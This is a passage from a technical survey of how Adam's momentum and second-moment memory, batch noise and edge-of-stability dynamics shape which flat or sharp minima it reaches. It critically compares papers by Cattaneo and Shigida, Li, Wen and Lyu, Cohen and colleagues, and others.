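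The figure of −990 is unreliable, because the expansion is least accurate at the β2 for which it predicts the largest effect. On the loss ½θ² with η = 0.001, the modified loss at the default settings is ½θ² − 0.99|θ|, which is lowest at a distance of 0.99 from the true minimum. Adam does not stop there, since m still points downhill. The approximation fails because it assumes that the gradient changes little over the memory of v, but θ can move by about 1 in that time. With β2 = 0.95, the false minimum is only 0.01 from the true one.

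### When ε changes the sign

These formulas assume that ε is negligible. Cattaneo and colleagues put it inside the square root, dividing by √(v + ε), and the coefficient for coordinate j then becomes

A1 − A2 gⱼ²/(gⱼ² + ε)

When the gradient is far below √ε, the second term disappears. The denominator is then almost constant, so Adam behaves like SGD with momentum and penalises the squared gradient. At the default memories, the coefficient changes sign when |gⱼ| is about a tenth of √ε, or about 10⁻⁵ for ε = 10⁻⁸. With ε in its usual place outside the root, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 10⁻¹⁰, so most runs probably spend little time in this regime.

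### Full-batch experiments

Cattaneo and colleagues checked the approximation by training a network of about 100,000 parameters on 10,000 MNIST images. Adam's parameters stayed close to the corrected equation's predictions. But the run took 100 full-batch steps with β2 = 0.95, so it did not test the long memory that causes the difficulty above.

Cattaneo and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with full batches for at least 2,000 to 3,000 epochs. With β1 fixed at 0.99, raising β2 increased the gradient norm and lowered test accuracy. With β2 fixed at 0.999, raising β1 lowered the norm and increased accuracy. The averages cover five runs per setting in the first experiment and three in the second. Both results agree with the theory, and simple convolutional networks and vision transformers behaved similarly. However, the comparisons use the norm's peak after the initial period,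 so they do not show that the final minima differed in curvature. The researchers also avoided values of β1 and β2 so far apart that the loss spiked, because a smooth equation is unlikely to describe such runs.

### How batch noise alters the preferred β2

Whether the bias against flatness survives in ordinary training depends on the gradient noise. In their 2026 paper on batch noise, Cattaneo and Shigida measure this noise by the simple noise scale, the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by |g|², where g is the true gradient. When the batch size equals the simple noise scale, the total variance of the batch gradient equals |g|². Let λ = tr Σ/|g|² be the simple noise scale divided by the batch size, where Σ is the covariance of the batch gradient. Large batches have a small λ.

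Their calculation removes the memory as before and then makes several further approximations:

- It expands the correction in the noise and drops everything beyond second order.
- It averages over all orders in which the examples could appear in an epoch, and treats ε as negligible.
- Of the five noise terms that result, it neglects two because their coefficients are small.
- It treats a third, which depends on how the noise varies from place to place, as neutral on heuristic grounds. At the default settings the coefficient of this term is about −500.
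- It replaces the separate noise-to-signal ratio of each coordinate by the single number λ.

What remains is a coefficient for ‖g‖₁ that changes linearly with λ. Their formula gives these values for β1 = 0.9:

| Batch size | β2 = 0.9 | β2 = 0.95 | β2 = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch, no noise | 0 | −10 | −990 |
| 10 × simple noise scale | 0.8 | −7.2 | −791 |
| 2 × simple noise scale | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
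| 1 × simple noise scale | 8.0 | 18 | 999 |

A smaller β2 is better for flatness when the batch size is well above twice the simple noise scale, and a larger β2 is better when it is well below. If β2 is fixed at 0.999 and β1 varies instead, whether a larger or smaller β1 is better changes near the simple noise scale. Cattaneo and Shigida therefore recommend the default β1 and β2 for small batches and β1 = β2 for large ones.

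The theoretical reversal is less secure than the table suggests. For β2 close to 1, we can calculate the effect of noise on v without expanding in λ, if the noise has the same strength everywhere and the same ratio to the signal in each coordinate. Noise then raises v from g² to (1 + λ)g². This divides the length of the past steps by √(1 + λ), and it divides the response of 1/√v to old gradients by (1 + λ)^(3/2). The contribution of v's memory at β2 = 0.999 becomes

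−999/(1 + λ)²

which gets weaker as the noise grows but never changes sign. Its expansion to first order in λ, −999(1 − 2λ), does change sign, at λ = ½. The predicted reversal at twice the simple noise scale therefore seems to come from using a formula for small λ where λ is no longer small. Cattaneo and Shigida describe their predictions as directional and warn that the expansion may be inaccurate for very small batches, but at λ = ½ the full expression is already 44 per cent of its noise-free value where the expansion gives zero.

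### The language-model runs

The experiments still show a reversal with batch size. In the first set, Cattaneo and Shigida trained a Transformer of about 55 million parameters on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, until it overfitted. They fixed β1 at 0.9, varied β2, the batch size and the learning rate, and recorded each run's lowest validation perplexity. A larger β2 mostly helped at small batch sizes, but this trend gradually reversed as the batches grew. When they fixed β2 at 0.999 and varied β1, the trends also largely reversed with batch size.

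In the second set of experiments, which was closer to modern practice, they trained a 280-million-parameter Llama-3 model on about 25 billion tokens of web text, using AdamW and no repeated data. Training took 96,000 steps with batches of 64 sequences and 6,000 with batches of 1,024. At the end they used held-out text to measure the loss, ‖g‖₁ and the largest rise in loss within a small cube around the parameters. The trends with β2 again reversed between the two batch sizes. This is better evidence about flatness than the CIFAR-10 runs provide, because the rise in loss does not rely on the gradient as a proxy.

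But the two batch sizes differ in the number of steps as well as in noise. A memory of a thousand steps is about 1 per cent of the run with small batches and 17 per cent of the run with large ones, where v may lag far behind the current gradients. The scaling that Malladi and colleagues use also predicts a shorter memory for larger batches, for reasons unrelated to flatness. It multiplies 1 − β2 by the same factor as the batch size, so a β2 of 0.999 at batch size 64 corresponds to 0.984 at 1,024. Separating these explanations would require varying the noise while keeping the number of steps fixed.

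### Independent evidence for equal memories

For *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, Orvieto and Gower (2025) trained more than 1,500 language models to compare Adam with simpler optimisers. At 160 million parameters, with the learning rate tuned for each pair of memories, β1 = β2 was close to the best choice for all five values of β1 they tried. The best β2 rose with β1. In further runs with batches of 128, 256 and 512 sequences, perplexity with equal memories was never more than 0.3 points higher than with the best pair. The pattern also held with shorter sequences, a different dataset without weight decay, and models of 410 million parameters.

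These results strongly support the practical recommendation, but they measure validation perplexity after a fixed budget of mostly fresh text, where lower perplexity may simply reflect faster training. The batch sizes also span only a factor of four, so the experiments do not test the reversal over a wide range.

There is another explanation for the advantage of equal memories. Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adam Works Better with β1 = β2*, study how Adam's step responds when the size of the gradient changes slowly. If δ is the relative change in a coordinate's gradient per step, the normalised step is approximately

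sign(g)(1 + (τ2 − τ1)δ)

where τ1 and τ2 are the two memory lengths in steps. At the default settings τ2 − τ1 is about 990, the same number as in the modified loss with the opposite sign. If the gradient shrinks by 0.01 per cent per step, Adam's step is about 10 per cent shorter than it would be with equal memories. When the memories are equal, the first-order dependence on the gradient's size disappears, a property that Fernández-Hernández and colleagues call first-order gradient scale invariance.

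They tested this on six combinations of network and dataset, with β1 and β2 each set to 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. They measured how much the length of the update fluctuated from step to step after smoothing, but did not measure sharpness. For a given β1, setting β2 equal to β1 gave the smallest fluctuation in every comparison for four of the combinations, and in at least three quarters of the comparisons for the other two. When β1 exceeded β2, the updates sometimes grew explosively.

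Both theories give the same correction to the step, so a benefit from setting β1 = β2 is not enough to distinguish them. The benefit could come from flatter regions, steadier steps or both. The sharpness measurements on Llama-3 are more direct evidence about flatness, but they cover only one model at two batch sizes.

### How long the approximation lasts

Cattaneo and Shigida prove that Adam and its memoryless replacement stay within a constant times η² of each other for T/η steps, where T is any fixed length of time and the constant depends on T. With η = 0.001 and T = 1, the bound covers a thousand steps, about the length of v's memory at the default setting. For a run of 96,000 steps, the constant may be too large for the bound to be useful. The constant in the 2023 analysis also grows without limit as ε goes to zero, so the guarantee is weakest for the small ε used in practice.

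The theorem does not cover the much longer period of about 1/η² steps over which noise can move Adam along a minimiser manifold. The noise expansion, which is accurate only for small λ, can also break down there. As the parameters approach a minimum, |g|² goes to zero while the batch noise may not, so the simple noise scale can grow without limit and far exceed a fixed batch size, which takes λ outside the accurate range.

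## The view that Adam drifts towards its own kind of flatness

When the training loss is near its minimum, the average gradient is close to zero, but noise still moves the parameters. Suppose the minima form a manifold along the floor of a valley. Noise pushes the parameters up the valley's sides and the gradient brings them back, but each round trip leaves them slightly displaced along the floor. This displacement is of order η² per step, where η is the learning rate, so it takes about 1/η² steps to matter, or a million steps for η = 0.001. Building on earlier results for SGD, Li, Wen and Lyu argue that this drift takes Adam towards points that are flat by a measure specific to Adam.

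### How noisy labels move SGD

Most of these results assume label noise, meaning the trainer adds a fresh random error with variance σ² to the target at every step. A network that fits the true targets exactly then has zero average gradient but still takes noisy steps. For squared loss and one example per batch, the noise covariance on the manifold is Σ = σ²H.

The network with two weights shows the effect exactly. Let e = ab − 1 − δ be its error when the target is 1 + δ. SGD changes a by −ηeb and b by −ηea, so after one step

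new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²e²) × old (a² − b²)

The terms of order η cancel. Gradient flow therefore keeps a² − b² constant, and without noise the network stays where it first reaches the curve ab = 1. With label noise, e² averages about σ², and a² − b² shrinks by a fraction η²σ² per step. The network then moves along the curve to (1, 1), where the sharpness a² + b² is lowest. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, a² − b² halves about every 28,000 steps.

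The same thing happens in larger networks. In a direction of curvature S, the noise has variance σ²S, and the parameters fluctuate across the valley with variance ησ²/2, whatever S is. These fluctuations raise the average loss by ησ²S/4 in each direction, which adds up to

(ησ²/4) tr H

where tr H, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of all the curvatures. The extra loss is higher where the valley is narrower, so the gradients on its walls do not quite cancel, and their average pushes SGD towards the wider part.

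*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) first identified this drift, but its analysis covers only about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the parameters move about η^0.4. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proved that SGD reaches a point where the loss plus a sharpness penalty is nearly stationary. For small η, this penalty is the trace term above divided by the batch size. At larger η, it penalizes high curvatures more heavily, by a factor of about three for a curvature of 1.9/η.

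Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, tracked SGD for the full 1/η² steps and allowed any noise covariance. The covariance determines which measure of flatness SGD reduces. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, SGD moves randomly along the manifold while drifting towards a lower sum of the logarithms of the non-zero curvatures. With label noise, this random motion disappears and SGD reduces the trace. For one class of networks, *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that SGD with label noise gets close to the lowest trace anywhere on the manifold, again in about 1/η² steps.

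### The equations for Adam

Adam needs a second equation because its preconditioner changes during the drift. On a clock where k steps take time kη², the slow equations of Li, Wen and Lyu have the form

dθ = Π[P⁻¹Σ^(1/2) dW − ½P⁻¹∇³L[C] dt]

dv = c(diag Σ − v) dt, with c = (1 − β2)/η²

Here θ is a point on the manifold, and ηC is the covariance of the fluctuations around it. ∇³L[C] is the gradient of tr(HC) with C held fixed, so it points in the direction in which moving θ most quickly increases the loss added by these fluctuations. Π maps every small move back to the manifold along preconditioned gradient flow. In the second equation, v approaches the noise variance of each coordinate.

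As in Malladi and colleagues' scaling, c stays fixed and 1 − β2 shrinks in proportion to η². Li, Wen and Lyu choose this scaling because it makes v change at the same pace as θ. With a shorter memory, v would change too quickly for their method to handle, and with a much longer one it would hardly change.

With label noise, three steps lead from these equations to Adam's measure of flatness.

1. Hold P fixed. In the coordinates φ = P^(1/2)θ, Adam is then SGD with momentum, so it reduces the trace of the rescaled Hessian, which is Σⱼ Hⱼⱼ/Pⱼ.
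2. Let v catch up with the noise. The noise variance in coordinate j is σ²Hⱼⱼ, so Pⱼ = σ√Hⱼⱼ if ε is negligible.
3. Differentiate Hⱼⱼ/Pⱼ with Pⱼ fixed and then insert this value. The result is ∇Hⱼⱼ/(σ√Hⱼⱼ), which equals (2/σ)∇√Hⱼⱼ.

Adam's drift can therefore stop only where the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries,

Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ

has zero slope along the manifold. If v keeps pace with the noise, the drift lowers this sum all the way. If v lags behind, the sum may rise for a while, and the lemma that Li, Wen and Lyu prove covers only the resting points. They print the drift for label noise with an extra factor P⁻¹ in front and at twice the speed. The extra factor would carry θ off the manifold whenever P differs between coordinates, but neither discrepancy changes where the drift stops.

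In the network with two weights, the sum is |a| + |b|, which is also lowest at (1, 1). If v keeps up with changes in the squared gradients, a − b halves in about 1.4/η² steps. The noise level σ does not affect this rate because Adam divides the noise by the noise's own size. SGD's drift, in contrast, slows as the noise weakens.

The main theorem compares averages over many runs of Adam with averages over solutions of the slow equations. Adam needs on the order of (1/η) log(1/η) steps to get near the manifold. For the next T/η² steps, where T is any fixed time, the two averages differ by at most about η^0.25. Making this bound ten times smaller requires a learning rate 10,000 times smaller.

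### Why Adam concentrates curvature

Because of the square roots, Adam and SGD can favour different minima. Take a model with two parameters and one training example, whose output has slopes (√3, 0) at one minimum and (1, 1) at another. The diagonal of the Hessian contains the squares of these slopes, so it is (3, 0) at the first minimum and (1, 1) at the second. SGD's measure is 3 at the first and 2 at the second, so SGD favours the second. Adam's measure is 1.73 at the first and 2 at the second, so Adam favours the first, which is sharper by the ordinary definition because its largest eigenvalue is 3 instead of 2.

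Adam already takes small steps in a coordinate with high curvature, because the gradient noise there has raised v. It therefore penalises additional curvature in that coordinate much less than in a coordinate with little noise, and so favours solutions whose curvature is concentrated in a few coordinates.

Li, Wen and Lyu also define AdamE, a variant that divides by v^λ + ε instead of √v + ε. It reduces Σⱼ Hⱼⱼ^(1−λ), so λ = 0 gives SGD's measure and λ = ½ gives Adam's. They derive the measure for several other optimisers too, including Adam-mini, which saves memory by keeping one v for each block of parameters. The table applies these measures to the example, with both parameters in one block for Adam-mini.

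| Optimiser | Value at (3, 0) | Value at (1, 1) | Preferred minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| AdamE, λ = ¼ | 2.28 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Adam | 1.73 | 2 | (3, 0) |
| AdamE, λ = ¾ | 1.32 | 2 | (3, 0) |
| Adam-mini | 2.45 | 2 | (1, 1) |

Here too, a larger ε moves Adam towards SGD. A coordinate whose noise is much weaker than ε contributes to the measure in proportion to Hⱼⱼ instead of its square root.

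Adam's measure also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes so that one of them points along the slope (1, 1), the diagonal at that minimum becomes (2, 0). The trace is still 2, but Adam's measure falls from 2 to 1.41. This minimum now ranks as flatter than the one at (3, 0), provided the measure there is unchanged. Whether Adam's preference helps on a task therefore depends on whether the task's structure lines up with the individual parameters.

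### Sparse regression, where the preference helps

Li, Wen and Lyu tested a case where it does line up. The task was to recover a vector w with 10,000 entries, only 50 of them non-zero, from examples whose inputs were random strings of +1 and −1. They wrote each entry as wⱼ = rⱼ² − sⱼ² and trained r and s with label noise. With far fewer than 10,000 examples, many different vectors w fit the data perfectly.

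In this model the diagonal entries of the Hessian are 4rⱼ² and 4sⱼ². Both measures are lowest when one member of each pair is zero, so SGD's measure becomes 4Σⱼ|wⱼ| and Adam's becomes 2Σⱼ√|wⱼ|. The sum of absolute values is 1 for both (1, 0) and (½, ½), but the sum of square roots is 1 for the sparse vector (1, 0) and 1.41 for (½, ½). Adam should therefore recover a sparse vector from fewer examples than SGD.

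Adam's test loss fell sharply towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's declined more gradually as the number of examples grew. Both reached a low test loss with fewer than 1,000 examples.

Noise is essential for SGD to do this well. Li, Wang and Arora proved that, with label noise, the number of examples SGD needs grows only as the number of non-zero entries times the logarithm of the dimension. They also showed that gradient descent from a very large starting point, where the model behaves almost linearly, has an expected error of at least (1 − n/d) times the squared length of the true vector, where n is the number of examples and d the dimension. With 420 examples and 10,000 dimensions, the expected error is at least 95.8 per cent of that squared length.

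The AdamE runs are harder to reconcile with the theory. They used values of λ between 0.01 and 0.9, and even a small positive λ gave the same sudden recovery as Adam. Li, Wen and Lyu conclude that preconditioning causes Adam's advantage. But with λ = 0.01 the measure is Σⱼ|wⱼ|^0.99, which is almost the same as SGD's, so we would expect a curve close to SGD's. The difference between the AdamE and SGD curves may come partly from the speed of convergence or another detail of training that the measure leaves out.

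The sparse solution also lies outside the theorem, so the experiment supports a prediction that the theorem does not prove for this case. The theorem assumes a compact manifold on which the Hessian has the same rank everywhere, but here the manifold extends to infinity, and the rank drops when entries of r and s reach zero. Li, Wang and Arora had the same difficulty with SGD, because the resting points lie on the manifold's boundary, and they needed a separate argument to prove convergence. With Adam, √v also has infinite slope at v = 0, where the theorem requires a smooth preconditioner.

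### Matrix factorisation, where it hurts

In deep matrix factorisation, training adjusts a network of several matrices until their product fits a set of measurements of an unknown matrix. The unknown matrix has low rank, meaning that a few row and column patterns generate all of it. For SGD, a low trace of the Hessian roughly corresponds to a low sum of the product's singular values, which favours low rank. Low rank does not depend on the axes, so there is no particular reason to expect Adam's coordinate-by-coordinate measure to favour it.

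Li, Wen and Lyu trained two-layer and five-layer networks on the same data, with label noise. Adam sharply reduced Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ, while tr H stayed high and sometimes rose. As predicted, Adam ended with a larger tr H and a smaller Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ than SGD. It also had a higher test error at a similar training error.

This is stronger evidence for the theory than the regression experiment, because it tracks both measures during training and Adam lowers the one the theory predicts it will. The evidence that this preference causes Adam to generalise worse is less direct. SGD used settings from earlier work on this problem, while Adam used its default memories and a learning rate of 0.001, so tuning may account for part of the gap.

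### The ball's inertia drops out

The slow equations depend on β2, through c, but not on β1. Near the manifold the parameters drift so slowly that the average of the last ten or so gradients has nearly the same expected value as the current one. Fluctuations across the valley produce the drift, and inertia leaves their size unchanged to leading order, as in escape theory. RMSProp, which has β1 = 0, therefore drifts towards the same minima as Adam. Momentum is similarly neutral in the corresponding theory for SGD.

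This leaves no role for the mechanism that Heusel and colleagues proposed, at least at this stage of training. Adam's preference here comes from noise and the preconditioner, not from inertia carrying it over barriers. The result holds for any fixed β1 below 1 as η goes to zero, so inertia could still matter earlier in training or at large learning rates. The result is also compatible with the finding that Adam's memory can push it away from flatness, since that finding covers only about 1/η steps.

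### How closely real training fits the theory

The low-loss paths between minima of ResNets and DenseNets make it plausible to treat the minima as approximately a manifold. But large language models often do not reach the lowest training loss because, as Cattaneo and Shigida note, large pretraining runs have often made only one pass, or less, over the data. The valley floor then still slopes downhill. Each step's progress down that slope is proportional to η, while the drift is proportional to η², so the progress outweighs the drift unless the slope is very small.

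Label noise is a strong assumption for a network that fits its data exactly. Without added errors in the targets, each example's gradient vanishes at a perfect fit, so nothing causes a drift. Damian and colleagues point out that ordinary SGD stays stuck if it starts at such a point, however poor the solution. The assumption looks more natural in language modelling, where the targets remain unpredictable because the same text can continue in many ways. If the model's probabilities are accurate, then Σ ≈ H/B, as in escape theory.

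The scaling of β2 is further from practice. With η = 0.001 and β2 = 0.999, c is 1,000, so v adjusts much faster than θ drifts. This helps by keeping P close to σ√Hⱼⱼ. But a short memory also introduces the bias that Dereich and colleagues found, which arises when rare large gradients raise v. The bias moves Adam by up to about η(1 − β2) per step, which at these settings is 10⁻⁶, the same as η². Under the theorem's scaling, the bias becomes negligible as η shrinks. In real training, if the gradient noise is skewed, the bias could be as large as the drift, and with β2 = 0.95 it could be 50 times larger.

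The theorem also leaves out weight decay, which nearly all large language models use. At each step, AdamW shrinks a weight by ηλ times its value, where λ is now the strength of the decay. For λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, a weight of 1 shrinks by 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times η², and even a weight of 0.02 shrinks by twice η². Weight decay can therefore easily outpace the drift, and the two do not always move the weights in the same direction. In the sparse-regression model, Pⱼ is proportional to |rⱼ| or |sⱼ|, and AdamW's rest condition, ∇L + λPθ = 0, corresponds to reducing Σⱼ|wⱼ|^(3/2). This sum is 1 for (1, 0) and 0.71 for (½, ½), so AdamW's decay would favour spreading the weights out.

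Other results also suggest that weight decay changes the outcome substantially:

- Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if AdamW converges under a suitable learning-rate schedule, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss with a cap on the largest parameter.
- Lyu, Li and Arora (2022), in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, study networks whose loss does not change when all weights grow or shrink together, and find that weight decay then reduces sharpness throughout training.
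- *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026) reports very low Hessian eigenvalues for AdamW on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, along with a test accuracy about 4 per cent lower than that of other optimisers. Adding the same form of weight decay to other optimisers had similar results.

Run length may be the most serious limitation. The drift's natural unit of time is 1/η² steps, which is a million steps at η = 0.001 and 11 million at 0.0003. The longer of Cattaneo and Shigida's two Llama-3 runs took 96,000 steps. Over that many steps at a constant learning rate of 0.001, the gap between the weights of the two-weight network would shrink by only about 5 per cent, and by less if the learning rate fell during training. The drift may be faster in a large network, because one parameter can affect the curvature in many others. SGD often uses learning rates near 0.1, for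 which 1/η² is only 100 steps, so this kind of drift has much more time to act in typical SGD training than in typical Adam training.

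## The view that step size caps the curvature Adam can tolerate

A continuous ball with friction comes to rest at the bottom of any quadratic bowl, however steep. But Adam with the preconditioner P frozen diverges once the preconditioned curvature h exceeds a limit that depends on η and β1. The heavy-ball equation therefore omits a force that pushes Adam away from high curvature. This force exists even without batch noise, and it can act within a few dozen steps.

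### Motion in a bowl, step by step

In the rescaled coordinates the gradient is hx, and Adam's rules for m and θ combine into

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + β1 − (1 − β1)ηh) xₜ − β1 xₜ₋₁

Trying solutions of the form xₜ = zᵗ gives

z² − (1 + β1 − (1 − β1)ηh) z + β1 = 0

At every step, each root z multiplies one component of x. With β1 = 0.9, the motion depends on ηh as follows.

| ηh | Roots | Motion |
|---|---|---|
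| below 0.026 | positive, below 1 | overdamped: x approaches 0 without overshooting |
| 0.026 to 37.97 | complex, of size √0.9 = 0.949 | x oscillates and shrinks by about 5 per cent a step |
| 37.97 to 38 | negative, above −1 | x changes sign at each step and shrinks slowly |
| above 38 | one below −1 | x changes sign at each step and grows |

The complex range begins at (1 − √β1)/(1 + √β1) and ends at the reciprocal of that number. Instability begins when z = −1 is a root, which happens at

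h = 2(1 + β1)/(η(1 − β1))

This is 2/η without momentum and 38/η with β1 = 0.9.

Over most of the oscillating range, the continuous ball models the damping well, losing 4.9 per cent of its amplitude per step against 5.1 per cent for the algorithm. Both oscillate faster as the curvature h rises, but only the ball can do so without limit, because the algorithm needs at least two steps per oscillation. Adam takes four steps per oscillation at ηh = 19 and two at ηh = 38, and any further curvature makes the oscillations grow.

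At 1 per cent above the limit, the oscillations grow by 17 per cent a step with β1 = 0.9 and by only 2 per cent without momentum. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this faster growth is why Adam's preconditioned sharpness oscillates around its limit in training, while RMSProp's stays slightly above its limit.

### Full-batch Adam trains at the limit

The calculation holds both P and the curvature fixed, but both change during training. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen and colleagues asked whether the frozen limit is still informative. They began with frozen Adam. They took v from the middle of one run, then trained the same network again from scratch with v fixed at that value. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there, and the raw sharpness largely stopped rising.

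When v adapted as usual, the preconditioned sharpness of a fully connected network trained on all of CIFAR-10 in one batch levelled off at the predicted value. This held for every learning rate tested, for several values of β1, and for β2 = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The same happened with a convolutional network and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and with a batch-normalised Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. It also happened with eight adaptive optimisers, including AdamW, RMSProp and Adagrad, each tested at five learning rates and each with its own limit.

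The one exception was at extremely small learning rates, around 2 × 10⁻⁶, where the preconditioned sharpness stopped short of the limit. When Cohen and colleagues froze v at step 6,000 of such a run, the preconditioned sharpness immediately rose to the limit, so the adaptation of v must have been keeping it below the limit. They suspect that momentum can produce large gradients, and so raise v, even while the motion is stable.

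The raw sharpness behaved differently from the frozen case. In the fully connected network it kept rising after the preconditioned sharpness had levelled off.

### Two ways to end an oscillation

Something must stop the growing oscillation, or training would diverge. Plain gradient descent has only one way to do this, which is to move to a place where the curvature is lower. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen and colleagues explain the mechanism, following Damian, Nichani and Lee. If the parameters swing a distance x to either side of a central point, along the most curved direction, the average gradient over the swing is approximately

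∇L + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness and both gradients are taken at the centre. Stepping against this average lowers the sharpness as well as the loss.

The network with two weights shows this without approximation. Label noise moved it towards (1, 1) by keeping its error away from zero, and instability can do the same when the targets are exact. For η = 0.5, gradient descent is unstable where the sharpness exceeds 4, so it cannot stay at (2, ½), where the sharpness is 4.25. A tiny error there grows and changes sign at every step, and a² − b² shrinks until a² + b² falls below 4, after which the error dies away.

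Adam can also regain stability through v. Oscillation enlarges the gradients, which raises v and therefore P. A larger P lowers the preconditioned curvature even if the raw curvature stays the same.

On the one-dimensional loss ½Sx², this feedback leads to a simple cycle. As x shrinks, so do the gradients and v, and h = S/√v rises until it reaches 38/η. Adam can then alternate forever between x = η/38 and x = −η/38. The gradient has size Sη/38 at both points, so √v also equals Sη/38 and h is exactly 38/η. These positions don't depend on the curvature S, so with η = 0.001 and a negligible ε, Adam can oscillate within 0.00003 of the minimum for any value of S.

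The limit therefore constrains Adam much less than it constrains gradient descent. Reaching the edge of stability also doesn't by itself show that Adam has moved into a sharp region. Adam reaches it even on a fixed quadratic, because its gradients shrink.

In real networks, Adam regains stability both by increasing v and by moving to flatter regions. Over 200 closely tracked training steps in the 2022 experiments, a small learning rate produced a repeating cycle in which v rose, the oscillation stopped, and the raw sharpness kept increasing. At a larger learning rate, v rose and the raw sharpness fell, so Adam had moved to a flatter region. Cohen and colleagues speculate that the outcome depends on how fast v adapts compared with how fast the parameters move, which would make solutions sharper when β2 or η is small. They found this pattern when they trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 to a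 training loss of 0.1, both with full batches and with batches of 4,096.

The result for β2 seems to contradict the work on Adam's memory, where a larger β2 pushed full-batch Adam away from flatness. However, the experiments here measured the largest eigenvalue, while the memory experiments measured the 1-norm of the gradient. The memory calculation also assumes a smooth path, which Adam does not follow when its gradients change sign at every step. Neither result can safely be treated as a general rule about β2.

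### Differential equations that keep the oscillation

A central flow is a differential equation for the average path of an oscillating optimiser. For RMSProp, Cohen and colleagues derive the equation

θ′ = −ηP⁻¹(∇L + ½∇tr(HC))

with one unit of time per step. C is the covariance of the oscillations, and the second gradient holds C fixed. A companion equation for v includes the oscillations' contribution to the squared gradients. To find C, they require that the preconditioned sharpness never exceed 2/η and that only directions at the limit oscillate. The curvature term has the same form as the one that makes Adam drift along the minimiser manifold, but here instability supplies the fluctuations instead of batch noise.

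The equation is easiest to interpret for scalar RMSProp, which uses a single v for all parameters. At the edge, its effective learning rate is 2/S, the largest stable value, whatever η and β2 are. These two settings affect only the strength of the sharpness penalty. A larger learning rate η strengthens the penalty and so helps mainly by steering the optimiser to flatter regions, where it can take longer steps. A larger β2 tends to strengthen the penalty when η is small and weaken it when η is large, which may partly explain why experiments on β2 have given conflicting results.

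For ordinary RMSProp, v often settles at a value that depends only on the current parameters. The corresponding P is the diagonal matrix that minimises

tr P + Σⱼ gⱼ²/Pⱼ, subject to H ⪯ (2/η)P

where the constraint means that no preconditioned curvature exceeds 2/η. Without the constraint, the answer would be Pⱼ = |gⱼ|, as we would expect from an average of squared gradients. The constraint raises P just enough to keep the steps stable. RMSProp thus adapts to the Hessian although it only ever computes gradients.

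When η is large and β2 small, the flow reduces to preconditioned descent on L + (η²/4)T, where T is the smallest trace of any diagonal matrix D with H ⪯ 2D. If the Hessian has only one curved direction, we can work out T by hand:

T = ½(Σⱼ √Hⱼⱼ)²

This is half the square of the measure that Li, Wen and Lyu derived for Adam with label noise, so it ranks minima in the same order. Two different mechanisms, one of which needs no randomness, therefore lead to the same preference for curvature concentrated in a few parameters. The two measures do not agree for every Hessian. If H is diagonal with positive diagonal entries, T is half the trace, which is SGD's measure.

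Cohen and colleagues tested the central flows on six kinds of network, including a ResNet, a vision transformer and an LSTM, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and a synthetic sorting task. The flows predicted the average path and the loss curve over long stretches of training, but were less accurate at large learning rates and somewhat less accurate for RMSProp than for gradient descent. With its curvature term removed, the RMSProp flow went into sharper regions, took smaller steps and trained more slowly. The derivations are informal, so the evidence for the flows comes mostly from these predictions.

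RMSProp has no momentum. For Adam itself, the first model of this kind was the rod flow of Regis and Chewi, which treats two successive positions as the ends of a rod and follows its midpoint w and half-length δ. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, later corrected a subtle error in the original rod flow for gradient descent and derived the equations from a single function:

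Ψ(w, δ) = ½[L(w + δ) + L(w − δ)] − |δ|²/η

The midpoint w moves in the direction that lowers Ψ, while the half-length δ changes in the direction that raises it. If the rod points along a direction of curvature S, then Ψ is approximately L(w) + ½(S − 2/η)δ². The rod therefore lengthens when S is above 2/η and shortens when S is below it. Whenever δ is nonzero, a force of −½δ²∇S pushes the midpoint towards lower curvature. The heavy-ball equation lacks this force. For Adam, the rod must describe m as well as θ, because both change sign at the edge. It does not need to describe the average v, because squaring removes the signs.

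In the first tests, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the rod flow followed Adam's midpoint several orders of magnitude more closely than the ordinary differential equation did. But these tests used β1 = 0.8 for a fully connected network, 0.5 for a convolutional network and 0.4 for a vision transformer. Regis and Chewi report that the model works poorly at larger β1, perhaps because the parameters then repeat every four steps instead of every two. The later paper also derives a central flow for Adam and shows both flows tracking AdamW on a fully connected network with the default memories and η = 10⁻⁵, again more accurately than the ordinary differential equation. The rod flow captures how the oscillation's size rises and falls, which the central flow averages out.

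### The curvature along Adam's own steps

Fong and Yang argue that the preconditioned sharpness is not quite the quantity that Adam regulates. They propose the active curvature, which is the curvature along the preconditioned gradient:

gᵀP⁻¹HP⁻¹g / gᵀP⁻¹g

This is a weighted average of the preconditioned curvatures, in which directions with more of the gradient count for more. It can never exceed the preconditioned sharpness. For a quadratic loss and no momentum, one step changes the loss by

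−η gᵀP⁻¹g + ½η² gᵀP⁻¹HP⁻¹g

so the step raises the loss exactly when the active curvature is above 2/η.

The two measures differ when the gradient is small along a sharp direction. There v decays and the preconditioned curvature rises past the limit, but Adam hardly moves in that direction until an oscillation has grown. In a quadratic with 100 separate coordinates, the largest preconditioned curvature stayed above the limit because it kept shifting from one such coordinate to another. The next table gives typical full-batch values from later in training, scaled so that the stability limit is 2. GPT-2 medium is a language model with 355 million parameters, trained here on only 64 fixed sequences of text.

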